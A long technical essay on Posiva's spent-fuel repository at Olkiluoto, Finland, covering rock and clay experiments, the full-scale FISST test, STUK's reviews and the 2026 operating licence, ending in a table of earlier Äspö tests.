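Boring a deposition hole can crack the rock around it, and water could also flow past the clay through these cracks. At repository depth the largest stress in the rock is horizontal, about 25 MPa. When a machine bores a vertical hole, the stress that the removed rock carried shifts to the wall. The highest stress at the wall of a round hole is three times the larger horizontal stress minus the smaller one. The smaller one should lie between the stress from the weight of the overlying rock, about 11 MPa, and the larger horizontal stress, so the highest stress at the wall is between 50 and 64 MPa.

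Small cracks start to form in the gneiss at about 50 MPa, while samples break at 90 to 120 MPa. The stress around a deposition hole is high enough to start cracking, but well below the level at which samples break. The fuel then heats the rock, and the stress rises further because the rock can't expand freely. Thin slabs may flake off the wall, a process known as spalling. Tests on small samples are a poor guide to when this happens, because a small sample contains few of the weak layers present in a large volume of rock.

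Posiva's Olkiluoto Spalling Experiment (POSE) tested this from 2010 at a depth of 345 metres. The team bored two holes about 1.5 metres wide, leaving a pillar of rock 0.9 metres thick between them to concentrate the stress. They then heated the pillar. Later they heated a separate hole from the inside, which is closer to the conditions around a canister.

The damage was limited and mostly followed the layering and the contacts between gneiss and granite, instead of the simple pattern in which slabs flake off the most heavily stressed sides. The limited damage is reassuring about the overall strength of the rock, but a single strength value or a model of uniform rock can't predict where damage will occur. The result also depends on the rock in that one chamber. Chapman and colleagues asked Posiva to repeat such experiments in rock more like that of the disposal area, with different minerals,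 layering and stress, to find out how much these could change the depth of the damage and how easily water moves through it.

### REPRO: diffusion into intact rock

REPRO, which began in 2012 about 400 metres down, measures matrix diffusion in the rock of the repository site. In its first experiment, the researchers sealed off part of a borehole, filled most of it with a solid rod and pumped water containing radioactive tracers very slowly through the remaining gap. Tracers that diffuse into the rock and back out emerge later than those that stay in the gap, producing a long tail after the main pulse, from which the researchers can work out how fast the tracers diffuse.

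The second experiment uses parallel boreholes close together. The researchers put tracers in one hole and wait for them to cross the intact rock to the others. In LTDE-SD at Äspö, by contrast, the result came largely from the damaged rock near the surface of the sample. The third experiment uses gas, which diffuses much faster than a dissolved substance and so gives results sooner.

The tails in the first experiment confirmed that tracers enter the gneiss. SKB's groundwater task force had asked its modelling teams to predict the curves beforehand. As with LTDE-SD, their predictions differed considerably, although the layout is about as simple as an underground experiment allows.

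Even if no canister ever leaks, diffusion affects the safety of a repository at Olkiluoto. Rainwater or glacial meltwater will slowly dilute the groundwater, which could erode the clay, and salt diffusing out of the rock's pores would delay this dilution. Posiva found that dilute conditions could lead to large numbers of canister failures, depending especially on how deep into the rock diffusion could reach in its model. Posiva also assumed that water spreads out little as it moves through the fractures. This is a cautious assumption for a leak, because it brings leaked substances to the surface sooner, but it can be incautious for dilution. As Chapman and colleagues point out, dilute water on its way down would then touch less rock than it otherwise might, and the model's estimate of how far it gets could be wrong.

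### The 2015 verdict

STUK sent the government its opinion on the construction licence in February 2015. STUK (2015) judged that Posiva could build a safe repository and had investigated the rock sufficiently for that stage. It thought the rock would very likely meet Posiva's requirements by a large margin, and rated the groundwater chemistry work among the strongest evidence that the rock was stable. A separate review of the whole safety case by STUK (2015) also found it sufficient for construction, but asked for clearer arguments and less uncertainty about the barriers.

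The outside reviewers, Chapman and colleagues, considered the investigations generally of a very high standard and did not think any of their criticisms serious enough to stop STUK from supporting the licence. But they listed six subjects for Posiva to deal with before it started digging in the disposal rock, and several were central to its case on water.

They considered the Posiva Flow Log not yet fully qualified as an instrument. Only Posiva and SKB had used it much, few laboratory tests supported it, and it might count some inflows twice. Since the fracture network model relied on its measurements, any bias would carry over into the predicted inflows. The model was hard to follow through Posiva's documents because the modellers had devised many of its procedures along the way. Posiva also had few measurements of water pressure around the tunnels, which are easy to make and would have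 provided another check.

In Posiva's model, water spreads over much of each fracture. The reviewers' most important objection was that Posiva had not tested the possibility that water runs instead in a few narrow channels that seldom meet. If it does, more deposition holes would be dry and their clay would take longer to saturate, while the few channels that did reach a hole would carry more water. The water would also touch less rock, which could cut the ratio of contact surface to flow (F) to a tenth and the delay from diffusion to a hundredth. STUK also told Posiva to consider alternative models.

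They also called the classification "immature". They were unsure how Posiva had derived its inflow limits and how it would measure against them, and wanted some of this clarified before the licence was approved. They objected to requirements that used words such as "low" and "limited", because no inspector can check them. They worried that the fuel's heat might cause small or medium earthquakes within the first thousand years, much sooner than the post-ice-age earthquakes Posiva had analysed, though they did not expect the earlier ones to be worse.

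STUK turned much of this into conditions with deadlines:

| What Posiva had to do | When |
|---|---|
| Reduce the uncertainties about rock stress | Before building the disposal facilities |
| Show that the barriers can be installed as required | Before digging the deposition tunnels |
| Prove that the rock classification is reliable | While building the first deposition tunnels |
| Compare the fracture network model with measurements in real tunnels | During construction |
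| Study a wider range of future climates | By the operating licence application |
| Give a clear summary of the groundwater flow model | In the operating licence application |
| Justify the distances from fracture zones and the way it identifies large fractures | In the operating licence application |

It was reasonable to allow construction with these questions open, since Posiva could answer some of them only by digging more tunnels. But the arrangement relies heavily on the classification. Posiva loses some tunnel and money to a poor fracture model if the classification catches every bad hole, but if it misses some, the model's errors become errors in the safety case.

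Posiva began digging the first five deposition tunnels in May 2021. They total about 1,700 metres and have room for some 180 canisters, according to World Nuclear News' *First five disposal tunnels excavated at Finnish repository*. Posiva bored test holes from 2022, but it bored the first hole intended for fuel only in the last week of August 2026, after STUK gave a favourable opinion on the operating licence. Until then, it had practised accepting or rejecting finished holes only on ones that would never contain fuel. Nuclear News reports that Posiva will measure the first three holes in detail before boring more, and will reject any that deviate in shape or quality.

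## The full-scale system test in ONKALO

In 2018, for its Full-Scale In Situ System Test (FISST), Posiva installed all its engineered barriers together at full size for the first time, in one of the demonstration tunnels where it had practised classifying the rock. Crews lowered two canisters containing electric heaters into deposition holes about 420 metres down, surrounded them with clay, filled the 50 metres of tunnel above and closed it with a concrete plug.

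Posiva wanted to make sure that it could place canisters, then backfill and seal a tunnel, according to World Nuclear News' *Full-scale tests to start soon at Finnish repository*. It also wanted to follow how the barriers behaved in their first years. The company called FISST the first test of its kind in the world, although the Prototype Repository, an earlier full-scale test by SKB at Äspö, had already combined heated canisters, clay, backfill and plugs. FISST was new in using the rock of a chosen repository site and Posiva's own machines, all prototypes.

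In *Posiva update January 2019*, Tiina Jalonen, then Posiva's head of development, put FISST near the end of a longer sequence (Jalonen 2019). Posiva first tested materials in the laboratory, then parts of the system at reduced scale, then single components at full size, such as the POPLU plug. Commissioning came after FISST, first without spent fuel and then with it. The last step covers the whole first deposition tunnel, with 30 to 40 canisters, so Posiva counts its first real disposals as part of the testing.

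### Building the test

Posiva tested each prototype machine separately before the full-scale test. Crews placed the canisters and buffer in the summer of 2018 and backfilled from late summer to early December, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva plugs repository demonstration tunnel*. On 3 May 2019 they poured the plug's 130 cubic metres of concrete from 7 am to 7 pm, the largest continuous pour in ONKALO up to then. Because it was cast in a single pour, the plug has no internal joint, unlike POPLU's two-section plug, but its seal against the rock still depends on the grouting.

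The crews took about three months to fill 50 metres of tunnel. At the planned maximum of 60 canisters a year, with about 30 in each 330-metre tunnel, Posiva will have to fill some 660 metres a year, more than three times as fast. The comparison is a little unfair to FISST, because its crews were using prototypes in a tunnel full of instruments. Still, FISST showed that Posiva could fill a tunnel, but not whether it could do so as fast as a working repository needs.

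FISST seems to have kept roughly to its timetable, but the steps after it slipped. In 2018 Posiva expected to test the whole disposal process in 2022 and open the repository in 2023, and it missed both dates by years. Posiva's public accounts mention no faults in the building of FISST, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because the accounts are mostly short summaries and press statements. By contrast, the failed sheets and the hidden cavity at Äspö are known from long technical reports.

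### The smaller test that came first

About 500 sensors monitor FISST. Posiva had reason to expect trouble with them, because it had already run an instrumented buffer test in ONKALO. *Designing, Commissioning and Monitoring of 40% Scale Bentonite Buffer Test* (Kivikoski, Marjavaara and Rantamäki, 2014) describes how the Finnish research institute VTT built that test for Posiva in 2011, in a side chamber 140 metres down.

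VTT bored two holes 80 centimetres wide and about 3 metres deep, just large enough for a person to work in. Its staff stacked the clay blocks in a laboratory, drilled and cut them to take sensors and cables, and packed the remaining spaces with bentonite powder. A truck then carried the stacks, wrapped in plastic to keep their moisture constant, 270 kilometres to Olkiluoto. A piston in each hole took the place of the backfill and had to resist an upward push of 2.8 meganewtons from the swelling clay, equal to the weight of about 285 tonnes. Excavation had cracked the top 50 to 70 centimetres of rock, so VTT sealed that part with a steel collar.

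The heaters were meant to bring the surface of each canister to 90 °C. In one hole, VTT relied on water seeping in from the rock. It pumped salty water into the other, starting with 100 litres, and added a fluorescent dye to distinguish this water from natural inflow.

A clay buffer at 40 per cent scale behaves differently from a full-size one. The clay between canister and rock was about 17 centimetres thick, compared with 35 in a real hole. The time water needs to soak through a layer grows roughly with the square of its thickness, so with plenty of water the small buffer should wet in about a quarter of the time. Loose pellets filled more than a fifth of the small buffer's thickness but only a seventh of the full-size one's, so the small buffer also had a larger share of loose clay to even out. A modeller can allow for both differences, but the answer then depends on the model that the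 test was supposed to check, which is a good argument for repeating the test at full size.

Kivikoski and colleagues report that the heaters worked without trouble for more than two years. Each canister had six, of which three ran at a time, and VTT could replace them without taking off the lid. The test had about 110 measuring points, mostly for temperature but also for pressure, humidity and movement. After two years, 30 per cent of the sensors had failed, mainly because water leaked along and inside the cables. Some seals between cable and sealing compound were not watertight, some pressure sensors failed because of the way VTT had installed them, and the manufacturers' protection ratings were a poor guide to how the sensors would perform underground. The paper is about building and running the test, and it gives no measured temperatures, pressures or wetting rates for the clay.

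### How instruments change a test

If FISST's sensors failed at the same rate as those in the small test, about 120 of the 500 would still be working after eight years. Posiva used the small test to design the large one, so the actual number may be much higher, but its public summaries don't give it. Sensor loss is a common problem in such tests. In a data report on the Prototype Repository, SKB concluded that the measuring systems worked well but that more and more sensors were failing.

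The sensor losses were probably not random, because water caused most of them, and a sensor in wet clay is more likely to fail than one in dry clay. The surviving sensors would then be disproportionately in the dry parts, and averaging their readings would underestimate how fast the clay was wetting.

Cables can also speed up the wetting of the clay. The flow through a narrow round channel of radius r, under a unit hydraulic gradient, is πρgr⁴/8μ, with ρ, g and μ as in the formula for a smooth fracture. For a channel a tenth of a millimetre wide, this is about 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ cubic metres per second. Clay that just meets SKB's limit on conductivity, 10⁻¹² metres per second, would need a cross-section of 24 square metres to let through as much. Swelling clay can close a gap around the outside of a cable, but it can't reach a gap between the wires and their sheath. One leaking cable could therefore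 carry water deep into an otherwise almost watertight buffer.

A real deposition hole will have no such cables, so a leak along one makes the test a worse model of the repository. The direction of the error depends on what the engineers are measuring. Water that reaches the middle of the buffer early makes saturation look quicker than it will be. Water that escapes through a cable passage makes a plug look leakier, as happened in the DOMPLU test at Äspö.

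Engineers can reduce the problem by routing cables through the rock or by doing without them. In the small ONKALO test, VTT led some cables out through steel tubes in separate holes in the rock, which it then filled with grout. In a test of a horizontal version of KBS-3 that it developed with Posiva, SKB fitted 33 sensors to send their signals by radio, using seven transmitters and two receivers. CORDIS's *Development and Demonstration of monitoring strategies and technologies for geological disposal* reports that the European project Modern2020 later demonstrated that wireless transmission was feasible for repositories.

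However, wireless sensors need power, and a battery buried in clay runs down. An earlier European project, the MoDeRn Project (2014), identified further difficulties unrelated to cables. Sensors drift over the years and need recalibrating, and nobody can repair or replace one without disturbing the clay it measures. The test readings therefore become less reliable just as the slow processes become interesting.

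Taking cores from the clay, as SKB did in its Canister Retrieval Test, avoids most of this. Cores from FISST would show how wet and dense the clay had become, including in places where sensors had failed. But they would show its state on only one date, and taking them ends the test.

### Forecasts without published measurements

Few, if any, of FISST's readings are public. Posiva's summary, *Posiva's Onkalo FST (Full-Scale In Situ System Test)*, describes the layout and mentions a mathematical model for forecasting how the system would evolve. Hansen (2023), also writing for Posiva, adds in *Geological Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel* that a monitoring phase follows the early behaviour. Neither gives a canister temperature, a swelling pressure, a degree of wetting or a leakage rate for the plug, so outsiders cannot follow the results for any year of the test. If Posiva has published the readings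 elsewhere, they are hard to find.

More is public about the forecasts. In *THM Calculations for FISST Experiment in Finland*, Toprak, Olivella and Pintado set out to calculate the canister's highest temperature, the time to full saturation, how far the buffer pushes up into the backfill, and how uniform the different pieces of clay become. These are the right quantities to calculate, and most of them gave SKB trouble at Äspö.

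The calculation has to treat heat, water and mechanical forces together, because each affects the others. For the clay blocks the modellers used the Barcelona Basic Model, a standard description of partly saturated soil. As long as the temperature is constant and the clay deforms only reversibly, the model gives the relative change in volume as

κ/(1+e) × dp/p + κₛ/(1+e) × ds/(s + 0.1)

Here p is the pressure on the clay and s is its suction, the strength with which it draws in water, both in megapascals. The symbol e is the volume of pores per volume of solid, and κ and κₛ are stiffness constants measured in the laboratory. Compression is positive. In a deposition hole the clay has almost no room to expand, so the two terms must nearly cancel. As water enters, s falls and p must rise, producing the swelling pressure that seals the hole. The pellets need a different model because they have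 tiny pores inside each pellet and much larger gaps between them.

Modelling heat, water and mechanics together for the whole test takes a great deal of computing. The modellers therefore calculated only heat and water for the full tunnel, and used the results as boundary conditions for a smaller model that included mechanics and covered a quarter of one hole and the tunnel above it. Toprak, Olivella Pastallé and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional thermo-hydro-mechanical modelling of the full-scale in-situ system test (FISST)*, took the same approach with a simplified, linear form of the clay model. They set its parameters from laboratory tests on the clays used in FISST, and conclude that three-dimensional modelling of this kind is feasible. This conclusion is useful, but much weaker than a finding that the model agrees with sensors in the rock.

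Outsiders can therefore check much less here than at Äspö. SKB published detailed measurements from LOT and DOMPLU, so critics such as MKG could question specific results. Checking FISST in the same way would require the original forecasts, the sensor readings, and the position and failure date of each sensor. Posiva has let others use data from ONKALO before. VTT (2025) lists the POPLU plug among the test cases of a European project on monitoring data that ran from 2021 to 2024. The 82-page *EBS monitoring plan* by Bohner, Kivikoski and colleagues (2019), which covers monitoring of the barriers, is also public.

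STUK is better placed than an outsider, because it could ask Posiva for whatever it needed while it reviewed the licence. Its favourable opinion is some reassurance, though outsiders have to take it on trust. The gap in the public record also matters less for the far future than for the early years. The canisters had been in place for about three years when Posiva applied for the operating licence. Full saturation takes decades at least, so by then the sensors could have shown at most how heat spread and how wetting began.

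### FISST and the licensed repository

FISST and the repository share the same basic design, but several parts differ.

| | FISST | Licensed repository |
|---|---|---|
| Canisters | Two, with electric heaters | About 3,300, with spent fuel |
| Buffer | Blocks and pellets of Wyoming-type bentonite | Bentonite |
| Backfill | Granules, blocks and pellets, using Italian and Bulgarian bentonites | Swelling clay |
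| Plug | Reinforced concrete | Reinforced concrete |
| Tunnel | 50 m | Up to 350 m, with about 30 canisters |
| Installation machines | Prototypes | Production machines |
| Instruments | About 500 sensors | No cables through the clay |

The machines have changed most. The production machine for the buffer has passed its factory tests, according to World Nuclear News' *Manufacture of Onkalo buffer installation system completed*, and Posiva has tried out the production backfill machine underground. FISST used prototypes to place the clay, so its results are only indirect evidence that the new machines will meet the same tolerances.

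Posiva also replaced clay material during the licensing. The physics in the models stays the same for a new clay, but the laboratory values and the relation between density and swelling pressure change. STUK's *Statement on the operating licence for a nuclear waste final disposal facility* explains that Posiva had to describe even the smallest changes in detail so that the regulator could judge their effect on long-term safety. Reviewing a changed part therefore partly involves working out which older results still apply.

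The repository will also heat the rock differently from the test. Each canister will stand in a row of about 30, with more rows in the tunnels alongside, and all of them will warm the same rock for decades. FISST has only two heaters in a 50-metre tunnel. It can test the calculated temperatures close to a canister in its first years, but not the peak in the middle of a full panel, which depends on the combined heat of hundreds of canisters. For that peak, Posiva relies on its calculations and on the thermal properties it measured in the gneiss.

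## The trial run and the Finnish operating licence, 2024 to 2026

FISST did not show whether Posiva's own crews and production machines could do the whole job, so Posiva planned a trial run of the finished plant, from loading a canister to plugging a tunnel, with non-radioactive copies of fuel elements in place of spent fuel. It completed the above-ground part, in the encapsulation plant, in January 2025 and planned the underground part for late 2026. The government granted the operating licence without waiting for the underground part.

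### Four canisters and no fuel

In 2021 Posiva began digging an 80-metre tunnel for the trial, which it then called the Joint Functional Test. According to World Nuclear News' *Posiva crew gets to grips with drilling machine*, the company expected to start the test in February 2024, and the authorities would consider it as part of the operating licence. The German manufacturer of the boring machine bored four practice holes in the tunnel in late 2022, and Posiva's operators bored four more with the manufacturer's staff standing by. The operators found the machine hard to brace where the tunnel roof differed from the drawings, and they needed more clean water to flush out the crushed rock. Later accounts describe a 50-metre trial tunnel with four holes, so Posiva seems to be using only part of the 80-metre tunnel.

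The trial began in August 2024 in the encapsulation plant. Workers sealed dummy fuel elements in canisters and sent them by lift to a holding area 430 metres underground, a journey of about 50 minutes, according to Tu.no. Some press reports mention five canisters, but Posiva (2026) says it encapsulated four, which matches the four holes in the trial tunnel reported in Nuclear Engineering International's *Posiva approved to produce nuclear waste backfill*.

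With real fuel, the plant will dry the elements, lift them into the canister, fill it with argon gas and weld on the lid. Inspectors will then check the weld with ultrasound and with eddy currents, which are electric currents induced in the metal and disturbed by cracks. Four canisters are enough to show that these steps work in sequence, but they give almost no evidence of how often a weld will fail. Even if half of all welds were defective, a set of four would all be good about one time in sixteen. For the 3,300 lids to come, Posiva has to rely on separate welding tests and on inspecting every weld.

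The dummies gave off no radiation or heat. The trial also started inside the plant, so it did not cover the fuel's journey there. Posiva first tried that journey in November 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva completes test transport at encapsulation plant* (2026). A crew drove a heavy cask, without fuel, about 3 kilometres to the encapsulation plant and docked it to the cell where machines will handle the fuel. The same cask had for years carried fuel a few hundred metres from the reactors to the interim store. Posiva reported no surprises and plans minor adjustments to its equipment. It also plans another cask test but has no date for it. In that test it will try out the machine that moves the fuel and put the rules for radiation-controlled areas into force.

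STUK watched the encapsulation trial, paying particular attention to the operating instructions and the organisation's performance. Antti Tynkkynen, who leads STUK's work on the project, told the Swedish magazine Ny Teknik that both needed further development before the facility could start, according to Tu.no. This matters for long-term safety because a hurried crew's mistakes, such as putting too little clay in a hole, are hard to correct once the tunnel is full.

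In January 2025 STUK, the Finnish regulator, said it still saw schedule pressure in Posiva's operations, which might lead the company to proceed before fully taking account of its plans or nuclear requirements. STUK had stepped up its supervision of the organisation in autumn 2024. From the start of 2025 it also used methods from incident investigation to find the causes of what it had observed, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator on track for repository decision by year-end*.

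Posiva responded with leadership coaching and reports that its 2025 staff and safety-culture survey gave its best results ever. The survey is some evidence of improvement, but it measures how employees see the company, while STUK was concerned about what the company did when it fell behind schedule.

### Filling a tunnel with the production machine

In March 2025 Posiva tested the machine that will backfill the deposition tunnels. The machine nearly fills the tunnel, pushes clay granules in ahead of it, compacts them with large screws and slowly backs out. A driverless vehicle brings more clay from a loading station. According to World Nuclear News, the crew filled almost 12 metres of tunnel in about three weeks, and the required minimum was 10 metres.

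To pass, the crew had to reach a "backfill degree" of at least 98 per cent, presumably the share of the tunnel's volume filled with clay. According to analyses that Posiva had not yet verified, they exceeded this. The disposal tunnels are about 4.5 metres high and 3.5 metres wide, so leaving 2 per cent unfilled would be equivalent to a gap of about 9 centimetres along the whole roof. The clay should swell enough to close a gap of that size, but it would lose some density.

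The crew filled only about 4 metres of tunnel a week, roughly the same rate as in FISST and less than a third of what a working repository needs. Posiva blamed the tunnel floor, which was so uneven in places that the delivery vehicle had trouble docking with the machine. The crew adjusted the equipment and worked faster towards the end, so the machine can probably fill more than 4 metres a week.

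The boring machine and the backfill machine both had trouble because the tunnel did not match the drawings. If such mismatches are typical, Posiva will have to excavate more accurately, level the floors or make its machines more tolerant of deviations.

After the test, STUK inspected the clay factory in western Finland and allowed Posiva to start full production of backfill for the first disposal tunnel. Backfill was the first engineered barrier to reach that stage. The factory had about 4,000 tonnes of raw clay in stock. At a density of 1.5 tonnes per cubic metre, that would fill roughly half of a 330-metre tunnel, which has a volume of about 5,000 cubic metres.

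Posiva still had to qualify two other installation systems before the underground trial: the machine that places the buffer, and the vehicle that carries each canister to its hole and lowers it in. It planned to test them side by side in the last of the qualification tests. Posiva would fill the remaining 40 metres of the trial tunnel during the trial.

### Why the review took four years

The ministry in charge first asked STUK to give its opinion by the end of 2023, about 20 months after the review began, but STUK took more than four years.

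| Date | Event | Date then set for STUK's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Posiva applies for a licence from March 2024 to the end of 2070 | – |
| May 2022 | STUK accepts the material as sufficient to begin its review | End of 2023 |
| January 2024 | STUK asks for more time | End of 2024 |
| December 2024 | The ministry grants another year | End of 2025 |
| December 2025 | STUK asks for a third extension | End of June 2026 |
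| 4 August 2026 | STUK publishes its safety assessment | – |
| 22 October 2026 | The government grants the licence | – |

The most basic cause of the delay was missing paperwork. STUK could not issue its opinion until it had assessed and approved all the application documents, and it received some of them late, incomplete or inconsistent with one another. STUK said it got its second extension because Posiva had not completed the material (Dalton, 2024, *Finland Repository Delay / Regulator Gets Another Extension To Review Operating Licence Application*).

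Posiva also kept changing the plant, because it had applied for the licence while still building the encapsulation plant and developing the machines, and each change required new documents. Reviewing an application during construction saves time if the design stays fixed, but here STUK reviewed some documents more than once.

Test reports were also late. In the first quarter of 2025, after the encapsulation trial had ended, STUK told Posiva to establish the status of the plant's systems and of the test runs for the whole facility. Some months into the year, STUK still lacked most of the test reports for the systems that matter for safety, so it could not judge the test runs as a whole. To get the licence, Posiva therefore had to both complete the tests successfully and document them in a form that STUK could check.

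In late 2025 STUK gave a reason for the delay in its licence review that concerned the repository more than the paperwork. According to World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review*, STUK had found uncertainties in the safety case and still had to analyse their effect on long-term safety. STUK also said that Posiva had replaced the clay in its original plans with another, and that work to demonstrate the clay's performance was still under way.

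Posiva said in its summary of 2025 that the review had gone "fairly well" apart from small delays, though by then the opinion was two years late. The delay did not reduce safety, since the fuel stayed in its interim stores, and it gave STUK time to examine a change of clay. Under a stricter deadline, STUK might have left that change to the licence conditions.

### The replaced clay

In the statement that World Nuclear News quoted, STUK described the clay only as one of the barriers that slow the spread of radioactive substances, which could mean either the buffer around the canisters or the backfill. It did not name the old or the new clay, or say why Posiva had made the change.

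STUK gave permission to make backfill in 2025, months before it called the clay's performance an open question. This weakly suggests that STUK meant the buffer clay. But it could have allowed production of a backfill clay it was still assessing, because the risk would have been commercial, and Posiva could throw away clay in a warehouse. The choice of clay matters more in the buffer, which touches the copper and controls how much sulphide reaches it.

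Evidence from one bentonite applies only partly to another. The swelling comes from the mineral montmorillonite, and bentonites contain different amounts of it. Engineers therefore compare clays by the density of the montmorillonite alone, leaving out the volume taken up by other minerals:

ρₘ = fρ / (1 − (1 − f)ρ/ρₛ)

Here ρ is the dry density of the clay, f is the share of montmorillonite by mass, and ρₛ is the density of the other mineral grains, about 2,700 kg/m³. Suppose, for illustration, that the old clay was 85 per cent montmorillonite and the new one is 75 per cent. At SKB's design density around the canister, 1,570 kg/m³, ρₘ is about 1,460 kg/m³ in the old clay and 1,380 kg/m³ in the new one. The new clay at 1,570 kg/m³ would therefore swell as much as the old clay at about 1,490 kg/m³. That is almost exactly the lower limit for the bentonite that SKB used, which has a swelling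 pressure of 3 MPa at the limit and about 8 MPa at 1,570 kg/m³.

To recover the original pressure, the new clay would need an average dry density of about 1,650 kg/m³. If the pellets stayed the same, the blocks would have to be about 100 kg/m³ denser, so Posiva would have to press them harder and check that they don't crack or chip when a machine lifts them. A modest change in mineral content can therefore mean repeating some of the installation tests, although the holes and the canisters stay the same.

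Adjusting the density can't correct every difference between clays. Clays also vary in how much sulphur and organic matter they contain, which bacteria can use to make sulphide, and in how readily they wash away in dilute water. The company would have to measure those properties for the new clay in the laboratory and rerun the calculations that use them.

Other results, such as the strength of a concrete plug and the properties of the rock, depend little on the clay. Temperature measurements near a heated canister remain useful if the modeller allows for any difference in how well the two clays conduct heat. But FISST's readings on wetting and swelling apply fully only to the clays it contains.

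### STUK's verdict

On 4 August 2026 STUK said that the facility met the safety requirements of the Nuclear Energy Act and Decree and that there was no radiation or nuclear safety obstacle to a licence. According to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository*, the assessment covered safety during operation, the behaviour of the repository and its surroundings over at least 100,000 and up to a million years, and the readiness of Posiva's organisation. STUK therefore judged the organisation ready enough for a licence, although it had found earlier, in the encapsulation trial, that Posiva was not yet ready to operate.

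In the announcement, STUK did not explain how Posiva had settled the question of the clay or what had become of the uncertainties in the safety case. It proposed as conditions that Posiva bring forward its periodic safety assessment, add to some of its plans and update the long-term safety case. According to Xinhua, Posiva should make that update after the disposal system starts operating, which suggests that STUK expects operation to produce evidence that the tests could not.

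Tynkkynen similarly said that operation would give the first experience of how the plans, the systems and the methods Posiva had tested work in practice, and that Posiva must use that experience to improve safety. This is sensible, since nobody has run such a repository before and no test covers thousands of holes. Operation will show how well crews bore holes, place clay and fill tunnels, but it will reveal very little about corrosion or the wetting of clay in a dry hole.

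The conditions also require detailed plans and a safety justification for the waste disposal space before Posiva starts building it, according to Kaleva's *STUK puoltaa käyttölupaa ydinjätteen loppusijoitukselle Olkiluotoon* (2026). This could mean new groups of tunnels for spent fuel or a separate space for low- and intermediate-level waste. If it covers the fuel tunnels, it is among the most important conditions, because Posiva has dug about 1.7 of the planned 35 kilometres of deposition tunnel and about 95 per cent of the rock that will hold fuel has yet to be opened. The 2015 reviewers had doubted how well Posiva could predict such rock, and a separate justification for each new area would let STUK compare predictions with results as the digging advances.

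### The licence of 22 October 2026

The licence runs to the end of 2070 and allows Posiva to handle and dispose of up to 6,500 tonnes of spent fuel, measured as uranium, or about 2 tonnes for each of the planned 3,300 canisters. Posiva may also handle up to 3,000 cubic metres of low- and intermediate-level waste and bury half of it, along with small amounts of radioactive waste from Finnish hospitals and research institutes, according to World Nuclear News.

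For now the licence covers the fuel of only four of Finland's five reactors. The climate and environment minister, Sari Multala, said that Posiva may bury waste from Olkiluoto 1 and 2 and Loviisa 1 and 2, and that it could apply for an extension to add Olkiluoto 3, according to Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026). Posiva will need a further licence in any case, because it expects to go on until the 2120s. If it started in 2027 and buried its planned maximum of 60 canisters every year, it would have placed about 2,640 by the end of 2070, or four-fifths of the total.

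The main conditions concern what Posiva must do before and during operation:

| Condition | Deadline |
|---|---|
| STUK inspects the facility under section 20 of the Nuclear Energy Act and finds that every requirement for safe operation is met | Before the first disposal |
| Posiva submits a periodic safety assessment | Within ten years of the licence |
| Posiva submits an updated long-term safety case | Within ten years of the licence |
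| Posiva specifies and stores the essential data on the disposal operations, so that the State can have them | Available after closure |

The State takes over responsibility for the fuel once Posiva has closed the repository. The requirement to keep data therefore matters, because in a century the State will need to know which holes Posiva rejected, how dense the clay was in the others and how much water each took in, and nobody will be able to measure these things again. At Äspö, within about 20 years, SKB had lost the records of how it treated two copper coupons.

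Posiva could bury a considerable amount of fuel in the ten years before the first full reassessment. At 60 canisters a year from the start of 2027, it would have buried nearly 600 by October 2036, more than a sixth of the total, though a slow start will probably make the real number smaller. STUK can step in earlier if something goes wrong. But if the updated safety case revealed a problem with the clay, for instance, crews would have to dig out backfill and free the canisters from swollen buffer. SKB has shown with one canister that freeing it from the buffer is possible.

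### Licensed before the underground trial

In June 2026 Posiva still planned the underground trial for the end of the year. Crews are to take the four dummy canisters from the holding area to their holes, surround them with bentonite, fill the tunnel and close it with a concrete plug. In August the company said it still had tests to do at the encapsulation plant and, above all, underground. When it received the licence, it said commissioning was unfinished and gave no schedule for starting.

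There is no public sign that the underground trial has taken place. On 24 November 2026 World Nuclear News reported the cask transport as part of a continuing series of tests and did not mention an underground trial. At the pace of the March 2025 backfill test, filling the remaining 40 metres would take about ten weeks, so a trial that had not begun by the end of November would run into 2027.

Granting the licence before the trial run was complete reversed the order that Posiva had described in 2023, under which the authorities would consider the whole test in the licensing. When STUK gave its opinion, only the encapsulation half of the trial run, FISST and the tests of single machines were complete. Under Finnish law, Posiva still may not use the government's licence or put spent fuel underground until STUK separately decides that the facility meets the requirements for starting, as Nuclear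 Engineering International's *Posiva repository clears safety review* explains.

The order is easy to defend if the trial reveals only practical faults. If a vehicle docks badly or a lifting tool needs adjusting, Posiva can fix it and repeat the step with a dummy canister, and the safety case doesn't change. Posiva has also taken irreversible steps before each approval without much harm. It started boring the first hole for real fuel two months before the licence, which put only its owners at risk. World Nuclear News' *Drilling of deposition holes starts at Onkalo* (2026) gives a drilling time of about ten hours a hole and a target of two finished holes a week, well above the rate needed for 60 canisters a year. The centre of a hole may stray from the vertical by at most 25 millimetres.

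The order looks worse if the trial reveals a fault in the design, as full-scale installation trials have before. At Äspö, the sheets meant to keep the clay dry failed, and SKB had to change the order in which it fills holes and tunnels. Posiva's trial could meet a similar problem, because its classification allows much wetter holes than the one in which SKB's simpler method worked. If the clay swelled or cracked before the backfill covered it, Posiva would have to change the method, update the safety case and send STUK new documents after the government had decided. The trial may also miss such a problem, because it has only four holes and all of them may happen to be dry.

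Much then depends on whether STUK would delay a project that the government has licensed and celebrated as a world first. Its record suggests that it would. STUK let its deadline move three times and then missed the last one by about a month rather than give an opinion on incomplete documents. It also publicly criticised Posiva for letting the schedule drive its work. But those delays happened before the licence, when the government had not yet committed itself. The chief executive of TVO, one of Posiva's two owners, said in June that operation was more likely to start in early 2027 than in 2026. That leaves little time to carry out the underground trial, write it up, correct any faults and have STUK inspect the result.

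## What tests lasting decades can show about 100,000 years

Posiva's underground trial, when it happens, will add to a long list of tests. The table below sorts the main ones by use: building to specification, checking a model, or measuring the repository site.

| Test | Claim tested | Duration | Match to the final design | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Äspö tunnel | Surface surveys and boreholes can predict the rock at depth | 5 years of digging | Not the repository rock | Model |
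| LTDE-SD, Äspö | Dissolved substances diffuse into rock | 198 days | Not the repository rock; damaged surface | Model |
| LOT, Äspö | Clay withstands heat; later, copper corrodes slowly | 20 years | Clay a quarter as thick; plumbing-grade copper pipe | Model |
| Canister Retrieval Test, Äspö | Clay wets and evens out; crews can free a canister | 6 years | Full size, but with added water and no backfill | Model, building |
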